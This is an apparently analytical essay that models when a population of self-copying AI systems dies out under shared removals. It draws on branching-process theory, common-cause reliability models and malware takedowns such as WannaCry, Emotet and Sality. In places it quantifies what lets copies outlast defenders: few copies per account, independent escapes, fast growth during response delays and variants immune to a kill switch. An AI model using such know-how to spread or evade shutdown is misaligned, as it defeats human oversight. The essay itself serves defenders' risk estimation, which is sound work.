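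In Wang's model, if each authorised agent passes authority on to half an agent on average, R(p) is about 2p for small p. With p = 0.1% and γ = 1%, the total risk is about 1.2%, and making every agent ten times safer lowers it only to 1.02%. Safer agents cannot bring the risk below γ, which is a problem for someone trying to make such a system safe but helps someone trying to get rid of a population of copies.

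Crawley and Tanaka take a different approach that comes close to addressing the question. They define the members of a population as sharing a specified model, set of tools and resource budget, and this kind of sharing could lead to a common removal. But their equation for expected numbers would not distinguish between the last two columns of the table.

### The general inequality

A total removal is an extreme case of uncertain conditions that all copies share. Let Q be the probability that one founder's line dies out under the conditions that turn out to hold, and let a be the average of Q over all possible conditions. The probability that the lines of all n founders die out is the average of Qⁿ, which is at least aⁿ by Jensen's inequality.

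The proof is short. For n of 1 or more, the graph of xⁿ never curves downwards for positive x, so it never lies below its tangent at x = a:

xⁿ ≥ aⁿ + naⁿ⁻¹(x − a).

Substituting Q for x and averaging both sides eliminates the last term, because the average of Q − a is zero. The average of Qⁿ is therefore at least aⁿ.

The gap can be large even if nobody removes anything. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 or 0.6, with equal chance, depending on how good defences are everywhere. At 0.5, m is exactly 1 and extinction is certain. At 0.6, q is (0.4/0.6)² = 0.444. Raising the average of these two extinction probabilities, 0.722, to the tenth power gives 3.9%, but the correct answer for ten founders is 50.0%, because there is a 50% chance that every line is doomed. Using the average success probability of 0.55 would give 1.8%, the figure from the running example. As the number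 of founders grows, the extinction probability approaches the probability that shared conditions doom every line, which includes c.

Software engineers encountered the same inequality when they had several teams write the same program separately to improve reliability. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) describes the Eckhardt-Lee (EL) model, in which the teams tend to find the same inputs difficult. Two programs then fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never spoke to each other, because the average of the squared failure probability exceeds the square of the average.

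*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether programs written by AI agents fail independently. At least two versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, while about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. These failures were programming errors, not takedowns. The agents, models and programming languages varied, and the paper concludes that such variety doesn't automatically produce different behaviour.

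Jensen's inequality applies here only because the founders all respond to conditions in the same way. According to *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, programs that are different by design can in theory do better than independent ones. Likewise, if conditions that hurt one line help another, the probability that both die out is lower than the product of their separate probabilities, an advantage that identical copies don't have.

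Correlation also makes it more likely that every line survives, since the proof also works with 1 − Q in place of Q. With two founders and separate 30% hazards, both lines die out with probability 59%, both survive with probability 5%, and exactly one survives with probability 36%. If the hazard is shared, these probabilities are 61%, 8% and 31%. The expected number of surviving lines is 0.46 either way, so sharing only moves probability from one line surviving to both or neither surviving. With ten founders, the chance that all ten escape removal (leaving aside their other risks) is 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% for separate hazards and 70% for a shared one. A defender who relies on a shared removal therefore has only one chance to succeed, and if it fails, more lines keep running than typically would after ten separate removal attempts.

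### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have calculated with shared failures since the 1970s, because such failures defeat redundancy. A plant may have two pressure sensors in case one breaks, but that is little help if they share a pipe and it clogs. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which is perhaps still the most widely used. It splits the failure rate λ of each component, or channel, into a part for independent failures and a part for failures from a common cause. The common-cause part divided by the total is β:

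λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

The model assumes that a common-cause failure disables every channel. For a system with two channels that fails only if both do, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability of being in a failed state as roughly

[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2,

where τ is the time between tests. With λτ = 0.02 and β = 5%, the first term is 0.00012 and the second is 0.0005. Common causes account for only one failure in twenty of any given channel, yet they produce about four-fifths of the risk to the system. Changing the arrangement of the channels alters the first term and leaves the second as it is, in the same way that adding founders reduces qⁿ and leaves c alone.

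| Reliability engineering | Population of copies |
|---|---|
| Channel | One founder's line |
| Failure of a channel | The line dies out |
| Failure of all channels | Extinction |
| Independent failure | A line dies out by itself |
| Common-cause failure | Total shared removal |
| Root cause | The defender's action or another triggering event |
| Coupling factor | What the copies share, such as an account |

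β and c are different quantities, since β is a fraction of failures and c is the probability of an event. In the ten-founder example, the shared removal occurs in 0.3/0.769 = 39% of the cases in which a given founder's line dies out. That is the nearest thing to β, although some of those lines would have died out anyway.

For industrial equipment the values are much lower. A checklist of 37 questions in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, gives 0.5% to 5% for signal-processing units and 1% to 10% for sensors and parts such as valves. An older checklist by Humphreys gives up to 30% if every aspect of design and operation gets the worst rating. Applying any of these values to AI copies would be a mistake, because Rausand and Lundteigen call the IEC scores somewhat arbitrary, and the checklists assign lower values to equipment with separation and diversity, which identical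 copies may lack.

Assuming that a common cause always disables everything is cautious for an engineer, because the real system will probably do better, but optimistic for someone hoping that a population of copies will die out. The multiple beta-factor model, which Per Hokstad developed for a calculation method called PDS, allows for causes that disable only some channels. Its multiplier for losing all of them falls from 1.0 with two channels to 0.5 with three and 0.15 with six. These multipliers rest on expert judgement, but a similar decline is plausible for copies. A larger population is more likely to include a copy that the event misses, so c may fall as n rises, which would also lower the floor.

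### When a few copies escape

Suppose there are N copies, and an event leaves each of them running with probability s, independently of the others. A given copy's line can end in two ways. The event removes the copy with probability 1 − s, or the copy escapes and its line dies out later, with probability sq. Together these make 1 − s(1 − q), and all N lines end with probability

[1 − s(1 − q)]ᴺ ≈ e^(−sN(1 − q)).

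For 1,000 copies with q = 0.669, removing 99% at random gives (1 − 0.01 × 0.331)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 3.6%. Removing 99.9% gives 72%.

| Coverage | Expected survivors | Probability that none is left | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% | 3.6% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 72% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% | 97% |

The approximation depends on s and N only through sN, the expected number of survivors. An almost complete removal can still leave ten copies, which is close to where the running example starts. Exactly ten survivors would die out with probability 1.8%. The figure here is twice that because the number of survivors varies, which is another case of Jensen's inequality. To make extinction 95% likely, the event must leave an average of no more than 0.16 copies, which requires coverage of 99.984% for 1,000 copies and 99.9984% for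 10,000.

All this assumes that the removal happens. If its probability is 30%, the extinction probability for 1,000 copies is 30% when the removal is total, 21.6% when coverage is 99.9%, and 1.1% when coverage is 99%. At any fixed coverage below 100%, the 30% floor disappears, because a large enough population is almost certain to leave survivors that persist.

The formula assumes that survivors have the same prospects as any other copy, with all their attempts still ahead of them. Survivors that differ from other copies need a separate adjustment. The formula also assumes that the removal doesn't reduce later success rates, as a patch might, and that no second removal follows.

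The most doubtful assumption is that copies escape independently. Suppose the 1,000 copies run from ten accounts with 100 copies each, and a provider finds and closes each account with probability 0.99. Average coverage is still 99%, but copies now escape in batches of 100, and a batch that escapes is practically certain to persist. The copies die out only if the provider closes all ten accounts, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%, compared with a 3.6% probability of extinction when copies escape independently.

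Failure models that give the same probability of losing any pair of copies can give different probabilities of losing a larger group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) compares 31 models calibrated to a common pairwise beta factor. Suppose each of ten copies has a 30% chance of removal, and any given pair has an 18% chance of losing both members. These figures fit an event that happens half the time and removes each copy independently with probability 0.6, in which case all ten are removed with probability 0.5 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.3%. They also fit a 15.5% chance that all the copies are removed together, with a separate 17.1% risk for each copy otherwise. All ten are then removed with probability 15.5%, about fifty times as often.

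Uncertainty about coverage has a similar effect. If coverage is equally likely to be 99% or 99.9%, the 1,000 copies have a 38% chance of dying out. Using the average coverage of 99.45% gives 16%. An estimate of coverage therefore needs a range, and the extinction formula has to be applied across that range before averaging the results.

Engineers' binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, also assumes independent escapes. Shocks arrive at random, and each one disables each channel with a fixed probability, which corresponds to coverage. Rausand and Lundteigen consider the model easy to use, except that the rate of shocks is hard to estimate because it requires a record of every shock, including those that disabled nothing. For AI copies, that record would have to include attempted removals that removed no copies. A list of only successful takedowns would make average coverage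 look higher than it is.

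## Calculate the effect of repeated removals and of one copy exposing the rest

A provider can close most of the copies' accounts more than once. If shared removals keep happening, the outcome depends on whether the survivors of each one can rebuild their numbers before the next. The calculation therefore also needs the growth rate between removals, r, and the average number of removals per unit of time, δ. In the first version, δ doesn't depend on how many copies are running. In a later version, it rises with their number, because each additional copy is another that somebody might find.

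### The condition for lasting survival

Suppose N₀ copies grow at rate r for t days and go through k removals, each of which leaves a share s of them running. The number of copies at the end is about

N₀ e^(rt) sᵏ,

and its logarithm is ln N₀ + rt + k ln s. Over a long period k is close to δt, so the logarithm changes by about r + δ ln s per day, where ln s is negative because s is below 1. The population has a chance of lasting only if

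r + δ ln s > 0.

For example, suppose the copies double every five days (r = 0.1386) and removals come every 30 days on average. In 30 days the copies double six times, which multiplies their number by 64. A removal that leaves one copy in 64 cancels this growth, so extinction is certain if each removal leaves at most 1/64 of the copies. Coverage of 98.5% is therefore enough, whereas a single removal had to reach 99.984% of 1,000 copies to make extinction 95% likely.

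The expected number of copies grows at the rate r − δ(1 − s). At s = 1/64 this is 0.106 a day, so the expected number doubles every 6.6 days and rises without limit, even though extinction is certain. Keiding (1974) calls this an "apparent paradox" in *Extinction and Exponential Growth in Random Environments*.

Growth factors multiply, so one bad period can undo several good ones. Suppose a population is equally likely each month to triple or to shrink to a fifth of its size. Its expected size grows by 60% a month. But a good month and a bad month together multiply the population by 0.6, and good and bad months are about equally common in the long run, so it tends to shrink. The average logarithm of the monthly growth factor is negative, although the logarithm of the average factor is positive.

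The expected number keeps rising because of rare histories with few or no removals. With one founder and removals that each leave 1% of the copies, the expected number after a year is about 5.5 × 10¹⁶, far more than any supply of computers could run. About 89% of that number comes from histories with no removals during the year, which have a combined probability of about five in a million. In a history with the typical twelve removals, growth and losses together multiply the population by about 0.01 over the year, so a population that began with one founder has no copies left.

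The paradox requires random timing. Keiding shows that when conditions repeat on a fixed schedule, the expected number grows without limit exactly when survival is possible. If removals happened on the first of every month, the threshold for survival would therefore still be about 1/64, but the expected number would also stop growing at that threshold.

### Where the condition comes from

Branching processes in random environments provide the general theory. Smith and Wilkinson (1969), in *On Branching Processes in Random Environments*, choose an environment at random for each generation, and it sets the offspring distribution for everyone alive at the time. Given that environment, individuals in a generation still reproduce independently, but sharing it links their fates.

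Smith and Wilkinson proved that extinction is certain if the logarithm of the offspring mean averages zero or less. Survival is possible if the average is above zero and environments in which almost nobody leaves offspring are rare enough. Athreya and Karlin (1971), in *On Branching Processes with Random Environments*, developed the theory for environments that depend on earlier ones.

We can derive the condition for repeated removals by counting each gap between removals, together with the removal that ends it, as one generation. After a gap of T days and the removal that follows, a copy has on average s·e^(rT) descendants still running. The logarithm of this number is rT + ln s. The average gap is 1/δ days, so the mean of the logarithm is r/δ + ln s. Multiplying by δ gives r + δ ln s.

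Kaplan, Sudbury and Nilsen treated removals at random moments directly in 1975, under the name of disasters. As Hermann and Pfaffelhuber (2018), in *Markov branching processes with disasters*, describe it, every individual survives a disaster with the same probability, independently of the others, and the population either dies out or grows without limit. Hermann and Pfaffelhuber add a formula for the exact probability of survival. For copies that never stop by themselves it is very simple. One founder's line survives with probability

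1 − δ ln(1/s)/r

if this is positive, and otherwise it cannot survive. In the example, every additional halving of s costs one-sixth.

| Share left by each removal | Typical growth | Growth of the expected number | One founder's line survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | doubles every 6 days | doubles every 5.7 days | 83% |
| 1/4 | doubles every 7.5 days | doubles every 6.1 days | 67% |
| 1/8 | doubles every 10 days | doubles every 6.3 days | 50% |
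| 1/16 | doubles every 15 days | doubles every 6.5 days | 33% |
| 1/32 | doubles every 30 days | doubles every 6.5 days | 17% |
| 1/64 | none | doubles every 6.6 days | 0 |
| 1/128 | halves every 30 days | doubles every 6.6 days | 0 |

The third column hardly changes, so someone who looked only at expected numbers would see little difference between a removal that leaves half of the copies and one that leaves fewer than 1%.

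Adding founders lowers the probability of extinction less than the independence rule suggests. When removals leave one-eighth of the copies, one founder's line dies out with probability 0.5, so the rule gives 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, for ten founders. Hermann and Pfaffelhuber's formula gives 18.7%. Smith and Wilkinson had already proved the general result behind this, that the extinction probabilities for one, two, three founders and so on form a "moment sequence". This means that the probability for n founders is the average of Qⁿ, as with a single removal, but Q is now the probability that one founder's line dies out given the dates of all the removals.

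### The cost of being hit together

At s = 1/64, simultaneous losses make extinction certain for any number of founders. Extinction is much less likely if the same average loss falls on copies separately. Each copy then disappears independently at the rate δ(1 − s), or 0.0328 a day. One founder's line dies out with probability 0.0328/0.1386 = 24%, and ten founders' lines all die out with a probability of about one in two million.

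*Catastrophe-Dispersion Models in Random and Varying Environments Across Generations* (de Lima and Machado, 2026) covers an intermediate case, in which each colony has its own catastrophe. A colony grows from one individual until its catastrophe strikes, and the survivors found new colonies. If the colony's growth rate is at least as high as the catastrophe rate, its expected size when the catastrophe strikes is infinite. This condition holds in the example, where the growth rate is 0.1386 and the catastrophe rate is 1/30. If every survivor founds a colony, the mean number of new colonies per old one is then infinite for any s above zero, so the population of colonies has some chance of lasting. If catastrophes instead strike all colonies at the same time, the threshold of 1/64 applies again.

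Shared removals reduce the chance of survival much more than separate ones only if each removal takes a large fraction of the copies. Shared removals contribute δ ln(1/s) to the survival condition, and separate ones contribute δ(1 − s). When a removal leaves 99% of the copies, the two are nearly equal. When it leaves half, ln(1/s) is 0.69 and 1 − s is 0.5, and when it leaves 1%, they are 4.6 and 0.99. Keiding makes the related observation that the difference between the two kinds of average disappears when birth and death rates fluctuate continuously. A steady series of small takedowns therefore has much the same effect as losing copies separately, even if each takedown hits several copies at once.

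Real removals would differ in severity. Bansaye, Pardo Millan and Smadi (2018), in *On the extinction of Continuous State Branching Processes with catastrophes*, derive the condition for large populations that lose a random share each time, and it again depends on the average of the logarithm. Suppose half of all removals leave 50% of the copies and the other half leave 0.01%. Extinction is certain because the average of ln s corresponds to a share of only 0.7%, which is below 1/64, even though the average share left is 25%. Using an average of reported coverage figures would therefore overstate the chance of survival.

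Removals may also cluster, for example because one takedown gives defenders information that leads to the next. If the pattern is stable over time, clustering does not move the threshold, but it changes how long a population on the threshold lasts. In *Branching processes in correlated random environment*, Chen and Guillotin-Plantard (2019) find that such a population's probability of surviving n generations falls roughly like 1/n^(1−H), where H measures how persistent the conditions are. Ignoring constants and slowly changing factors, the probability of surviving 1,000 generations is on the order of 3% for independent conditions (H = 0.5) and 25% for H = 0.8. Survival is more likely with persistent conditions because they also produce long quiet spells, and a population that gets one first can build up a reserve.

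### How soon is certain?

Even when extinction is certain, it may take a long time. With removals that leave 1%, about 64% of single-founder lines vanish at the first removal. The few lines that survive the early removals can have very many copies, which makes them hard to eliminate. Hermann and Pfaffelhuber calculate the long-run rate at which the probability of still having a copy decays. In this example it is 0.016% a day, a half-life of nearly twelve years. The half-life is about seven months for removals that leave 0.1%, and three weeks for total removals. Coverage just past the threshold is therefore of little use to a defender who cares about the next year or two.

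*A random walk with catastrophes* (Ben-Ari, Roitershtein and Schinazi, 2017) gives a more extreme case. Instead of multiplying, the population grows by one with probability 0.4 at each step, and otherwise each individual has a 1% chance of dying. The population is certain to reach zero eventually, but it hovers around 67 individuals, and the expected wait is at least 10²⁴ steps. Any limit on the number of copies, such as a finite supply of suitable machines, would also make eventual extinction certain in a model of this kind, but that certainty would not help us estimate the risk of extinction this century.

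### Removals that leave nobody

If removals are total, s is zero, ln s is minus infinity, and no growth rate can prevent eventual extinction. The probability that no total removal has happened after t days is e^(−δt), which goes to zero however many copies there are. Even if total removals came only once in ten years on average, a population would have at most a 37% chance of lasting ten years and a 0.005% chance of lasting a hundred. Extinction is also certain eventually if only a small fraction of removals are total, because a single total removal eliminates every copy.

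All this assumes that δ stays constant. If the rate of total removals changes over time, the probability that at least one ever occurs is, as Hermann and Pfaffelhuber write it,

c = 1 − exp(−∫δ(t) dt),

where the integral adds up the rate over all future time. Survival is possible only if that total is finite. Suppose the rate starts at one per 30 days and halves every 30 days, perhaps because defenders lose interest. The total is then 1.44, and the population has a 24% chance of never meeting a total removal. This c fits directly into the formula c + (1 − c)qⁿ for a single removal, which gives 76.8% for the ten founders of the running example.

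If the rate falls more slowly, extinction may still be certain. A rate of 1/(30 + t) per day after t days also starts at one per 30 days and tends to zero, but its total over time is infinite, so extinction remains certain. A population then has a 7.6% chance of escaping for a year and a 0.8% chance of escaping for ten. A few months of data would not be enough to distinguish these two patterns, which is a good reason to calculate for a stated period and not for all time.

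A removal can also delete some copies and leave the others untouched. In *Invasion rate versus diversity in population dynamics with catastrophes* (2020), each catastrophe kills every individual of one type, and a constant fraction of births start new types. The probability that a type survives to a given time is its survival probability in the ordinary branching process multiplied by the probability that no catastrophe has hit it by then. Every type eventually dies out, but the population as a whole may survive.

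### Large populations that die in one step

Vladimir Vatutin and Vitali Wachtel found that a population may not be small near its end if the process is critical, meaning exactly on the threshold. *Criticality for branching processes in random environment* (2005) calls a process critical when the logarithm of the offspring mean averages zero. Such a process is certain to die out, but it may take a very long time.

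In *Sudden Extinction of a Critical Branching Process in Random Environment*, Vatutin and Wachtel (2018) study how populations that have survived a long time finally die out. They assume that the logarithm of the mean number of offspring has infinite variance, with extreme values in both directions. Such a population typically grows exponentially large before one catastrophic environment wipes it out in a single generation. If the variance is finite and some further mild conditions hold, the population has already become small by its last generation.

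For removals with a fixed coverage, the variance is finite, so a critical population would dwindle before it disappeared. Sudden extinction in Vatutin and Wachtel's sense requires occasional removals far more severe than the usual ones, and comparably large gains. It also appears only in an average over all possible sequences of environments. In a single typical sequence, the population passes through a series of bottlenecks and dies out at one of them because too few copies remain.

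The result is too specialised to support predictions about AI copies, but it undermines the idea that a large population must be safe.

### One discovery exposes every copy

So far we have assumed that the rate of removals doesn't depend on the number of copies. This may be reasonable when removals result from a general change in a provider's policy. But if defenders act because they have found a copy, having more copies makes a discovery more likely. One discovery can then expose the rest, for example through a shared account or a trace that all the copies leave.

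In the simplest version, each copy produces another at rate λ, somebody discovers each copy at rate h, and the first discovery removes the whole population at once. Copies never stop for any other reason. With k copies running, new copies appear at a total rate of λk and discoveries happen at a total rate of hk. The probability that the next event is a new copy and not a discovery is therefore

λk/(λk + hk) = λ/(λ + h),

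whatever k is. To grow from n copies to K, the population needs K − n such events in a row, and so

P(n copies grow to K) = (λ/(λ + h))^(K − n).

With λ = 0.1386 a day (again a doubling time of five days) and h = 0.001 a day, a copy would run for 1,000 days on average before anyone noticed it. The chance that a discovery comes before the next new copy is only 0.7%. But one founder has only a 49% chance of reaching 100 copies and a 0.08% chance of reaching 1,000. The probability of reaching K copies goes to zero as K rises, so extinction is certain at any growth rate.

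Populations that reach 100 copies take about 37 days on average to do so, and those that reach 1,000 take about 54. In the 17 days between those two points, the probability of remaining undiscovered drops from about one-half to less than one in a thousand. Exponential growth helps the defenders here because the number of copies that someone might find grows just as quickly.

These probabilities depend only on the ratio of h to λ. Copies that multiply half as fast and are half as easy to discover reach 1,000 with the same probability, only later. The probabilities would also be nearly the same if each act of copying carried a 0.7% risk of discovery and running carried none. If copies also stop for ordinary reasons, the line may die out without being discovered, and each additional copy adds a discovery risk of about h/r instead of h/λ.

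Starting with ten founders barely helps when all copies share a fate. Ten founders reach 1,000 copies with a probability of 0.081%, compared with 0.076% for one, because they skip only the first nine of the 999 steps. If the founders' lines are discovered separately, so that a discovery ends only one line, at least one of the ten reaches 100 copies with a probability of 99.9%. All ten reach 100 with a probability of 0.081%. This equals the probability that ten founders with a shared fate reach 1,000 copies between them, because a shared fate requires every line to escape discovery.

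If each discovery removed only the copy found, the model would be an ordinary branching process with loss rate h. One founder's line would die out with probability h/λ, or 0.7%, and survive with probability of about 99%. Both versions have the same rates of copying and discovery, so the difference between 99% and zero comes entirely from what happens after a discovery.

Mathematicians have studied this kind of process, though not for AI copies. *Population processes with unbounded extinction rate conditioned to non-extinction* (2016) considers populations that jump from size k straight to zero at a rate that may rise with k. The discovery model is the case where that rate is hk. *Unique Quasi-Stationary Distribution, with a possibly stabilizing extinction* (2018) has an even closer motivation, a population threatened by predators that "can stay hidden as long as the population size is not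 too large".

### A delay between discovery and removal

Defenders need time to understand what they have found and to arrange a removal. In the meantime the copies keep multiplying. If the removal comes D days after the first discovery and is still total, the population grows by an average factor of e^(λD) in between. For one founder, the probability of reaching K copies before the removal works out as

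(1 − e^(−λD) h/(λ + h))^(K − 1).

If the number of copies grows by some factor during the delay, the delay reduces the risk attached to each further copy by the same factor. The results below use the same rates as before.

| Delay | Reaches 100 copies | Reaches 1,000 copies | Reaches 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.08% | practically zero |
| 5 days | 70% | 2.8% | practically zero |
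| 15 days | 91% | 41% | 0.01% |
| 30 days | 99% | 89% | 33% |

Only the conclusion about size fails when removal is delayed. A population of 1,000 copies would be extremely unlikely with immediate removal, but it is to be expected with a delay of a month. Extinction is still certain, because a total removal eventually follows the first discovery. The result about founders also holds. With a delay of 15 days, ten founders reach 1,000 copies with a probability of about 44%, compared with 41% for one founder.

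A delay that varies is worse than a fixed one with the same average. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, de Lima and Machado's result about colony sizes applies to the growth after discovery. The expected number of copies at removal is then infinite once the average delay reaches 1/λ, which is 7.2 days here. Like the earlier expected numbers, this one comes from rare cases, here the few removals that take very long. The average response time is therefore a poor guide to the largest population a defender may face.

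### Discoveries that don't expose everyone

Removals may also be incomplete, and the effect depends on which copies survive. Suppose first that only one discovery in ten leads to the removal of all the copies, while the other nine remove only the copy that was found. The probability that one founder reaches 1,000 copies then rises from 0.08% to 48%. Extinction is still certain, because copies in a large population are discovered so often that one of the discoveries soon leads to the removal of them all.

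If every discovery leads to an immediate removal, but each copy independently has a 10% chance of escaping it, the first discovery rarely ends the population. Instead, the population repeatedly grows to around 150 copies, falls to around 15, and recovers within two or three weeks. Each removal has roughly a 2% chance of leaving no copies, so extinction takes about two years on average. If no copy could escape, most such populations would end within about six weeks. Frequent discovery still limits growth, and the population has only about a 4% chance of ever reaching 1,000 copies over all its cycles.

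Extinction is no longer certain if each discovery exposes a limited number of copies rather than a share of the population. Hermann and Pfaffelhuber mention earlier models of this type, in which catastrophes become more frequent as the population grows but the number of deaths in each doesn't depend on population size. Suppose each discovery leads defenders to one account with B copies on it. In a large population, the loss per copy is hB a day, and growth outpaces it if B is less than λ/h, which is about 139. With 100 copies per account, the loss is 0.1 a day against growth of 0.1386, so a population that has become large will probably keep growing. With 200 per account, it shrinks. Defenders find copies at the same rate and respond equally fast in both cases, so the outcome depends on how many other copies they can trace from the one they found.

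## Estimate coverage and speed from malware takedowns

Self-copying malware provides the longest record of defenders taking one action against many identical programs. This record can help estimate two inputs to the extinction formulas: the share s of copies left after a shared removal, and the delay before the removal. But a "takedown" may delete copies, stop them from spreading, or only cut them off from the criminals in charge. Extinction depends on whether a copy can still make others, and takedown announcements often leave that unclear.

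### WannaCry's off switch

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in Windows file sharing, and encrypted its victims' files for ransom. Mackenzie explains in *WannaCry Aftershock* that every copy was the same file. Each copy looked up a particular web domain when it started and quit if it got an answer. At first nobody had registered the domain, so every copy kept running.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, noticed the lookups and registered the domain as a routine step, without knowing what that would do. Cisco Talos dates the first lookups to 07:24 UTC, while MalwareTech's *How to accidentally stop a global cyber attacks* (2017) puts the start at about 8:00. Silicon UK's *How One Security Reseacher Stopped WannaCry Ransomware Attack* puts the registration at about 16:30 but doesn't state the time zone, so he probably registered the domain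 eight or nine hours after the lookups began.

By then the worm had reached at least 200,000 machines. Growing from one machine to 200,000 takes about 18 doublings, so the number of infected machines doubled roughly every half-hour. Although eight hours is very fast for a takedown, it was slow relative to the worm's growth. Copies that double every five days, as in the earlier examples, would take about three months to double 18 times.

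The switch deleted no copies, and it didn't stop those already running, because a copy looked up the domain only when it started. But *WannaCry* (2017), from Hutchins's employer Kryptos Logic, notes that the worm stopped searching for new victims after 24 hours, until the next reboot. New copies that could reach the domain therefore had no offspring from that afternoon on, and most of the older ones should have stopped spreading within a day.

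Some copies clearly didn't stop, because the worm kept spreading. Kryptos Logic estimates that it broke into another two to three million machines over the next two weeks, where the new copies looked up the domain and quit. Kryptos Logic mentions that some firewall operators and internet providers may have blocked the domain, which would have disabled the switch for every machine on their networks.

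Defenders also had to keep the domain running. Attackers flooded it with traffic from other botnets (networks of hijacked machines), and Kryptos Logic thinks the outbreak could have resumed if the domain had gone down in the first 48 hours. In the models, a shared removal is a single event, but this one depended on somebody keeping the domain online, and Mackenzie was still urging that two years later.

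Edited versions of the worm appeared almost at once. *WannaCry new variants detected* (2017) reports that registering a second switch domain on 14 May stopped about 10,000 machines, and Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes another domain, registered the next day. On 14 May, Kaspersky researchers also found a version that had no working switch and had not yet been seen in the wild. It couldn't encrypt files because part of it was damaged, so it spread without drawing attention.

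In the last three months of 2018, that single file accounted for 29% of the 5.1 million WannaCry detections at Sophos, the antivirus company that published Mackenzie's paper. Sophos detected the original file 40 times. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the variants, which made up 97.8% of detections, and the switch stopped none of them. The formula for a partial removal assumed that surviving copies have the same prospects as any other copy, which is badly wrong here because the switch stopped the original and immune copies replaced it.

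The original hadn't vanished, though. Jamie Hankins, who helped to register the first domain, said that it had prevented about 60 million ransomware "detonations" in June 2019 alone. This is compatible with Sophos's 40 detections, because a copy stopped by the switch never attacks a Sophos customer. The 60 million may be too high, since some edited versions apparently still look up the domain but run regardless of the result. Calculating s would require a count of all the copies, but Sophos could count only those that attacked its customers, and Hankins could count only lookups.

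### Conficker, Emotet and PlugX

Conficker, an earlier Windows worm, appeared in November 2008. Each copy generated a list of domains every day and checked them for instructions. From February 2009 a coalition of companies registered or blocked these domains in advance, about 250 a day at first. The worm's developers then released a version that generated 50,000 a day, and the coalition had to recruit more than a hundred domain registries to keep up.

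The coalition largely locked the authors out, but infected machines stayed infected. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology still counted nearly a million of them, although the authors had long since abandoned the worm. Estimates of the peak run from about 5 million to 15 million, so roughly a tenth of the population remained six years after the seizure. In 2019 Mackenzie still used Conficker's traffic as a benchmark for WannaCry's.

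The takedown of Emotet was more thorough, but what followed was worse. Emotet started in 2014 as a program that spread by email and stole bank details. Its operators later sold other criminals access to the infected computers. Police from several countries seized its servers in January 2021. US prosecutors estimated that 1.6 million computers had been infected over roughly the preceding nine months. The police then sent an update through the seized servers that made the malware uninstall itself on 25 April.

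Emotet returned in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version on machines it already controlled. By the following March, researchers at the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines. Emotet could have returned even if no installed copy had survived, because people who still had the program could start a new population. The formula c + (1 − c)qⁿ assumes that nobody starts new copies after a total removal. With c set to 1, it would have been correct about the removal of every Emotet copy but would not have accounted for the botnet's return within the following year.

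The PlugX operation came closest to using a true delete button. PlugX is a spying tool, and a version from around 2020 copies itself through USB drives. All copies of that version contacted the same server address, which the operators eventually gave up. The French security company Sekoia took over the address in 2023 for seven dollars and found that 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses contacted it every day. The malware also had a built-in command to delete itself.

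French authorities used this command first. The FBI then used it to delete PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States, under court warrants that ran from August 2024 to January 2025. That is about 4% or 5% of Sekoia's daily count, but the comparison is rough because Sekoia counted internet addresses, not computers. The command would presumably have worked in any country, but the warrants covered only the United States. The command also couldn't reach computers that stayed offline or infected USB drives that weren't plugged in.

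### Takedowns in 2026

Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf are botnets of routers, cameras and TV boxes that criminals use to overwhelm websites with traffic. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) reports that Aisuru had been active since at least August 2024, and that these two botnets and two related ones had infected at least three million devices. On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the servers and the suspected operators. An official statement, reposted by Alaska Native News as *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets for attacks targeting victims worldwide* (2026), lists the aims as disrupting communications, preventing further infections and limiting future attacks, but does not mention cleaning the infected devices.

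Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* (2026) gives an unusually good before-and-after record, because the company was already monitoring the botnet's orders. Attack orders fell from 686 to zero overnight. In the week of 24 March the operators brought 123 new server addresses into use, so they were trying to rebuild within days. Bitsight detected orders again on 15 April, 27 days after the seizure, from a new version of the malware. From then on the botnet averaged 521 attack orders a day, down from 1,559 before the seizure.

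The drop in orders doesn't show that s = 1/3, because the number of orders isn't a count of infected devices. The seizure left the malware on the devices, and the lower rate may mean that the operators had fewer customers or servers. The number of orders also never recovered, although a recovery would be expected if a population cut to a third of its size were growing again.

Kimwolf shows the same problem as WannaCry's variants, but it arose before the takedown. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that a version that no longer relies on domains a registrar can withdraw had been active since February, a month before the seizure. It is unclear whether the people behind the original Kimwolf made this version. Police arrested an alleged operator in May.

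Publicity had already disrupted these botnets twice. APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025) reports that Aisuru went quiet in September 2024 after researchers exposed it, then returned as new variants in October and November. In January 2026 a security firm disclosed the flaw that Kimwolf was using to spread, and Krebs on Security (2026) says the disclosure helped curtail the spread "somewhat".

Seizing servers shouldn't stop a botnet like Sality, which dates from 2003, because its infected machines pass instructions directly to one another. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the company and several governments disrupted Sality on 31 August 2026. Each copy kept a list of other machines to talk to and accepted any machine that answered correctly, so CrowdStrike joined the network, got the real entries removed from these lists and inserted its own machines. It couldn't contact copies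 behind firewalls, but those copies lost their lists when they checked in. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that authorities seized or acted against domains in the United States and three European countries at the same time.

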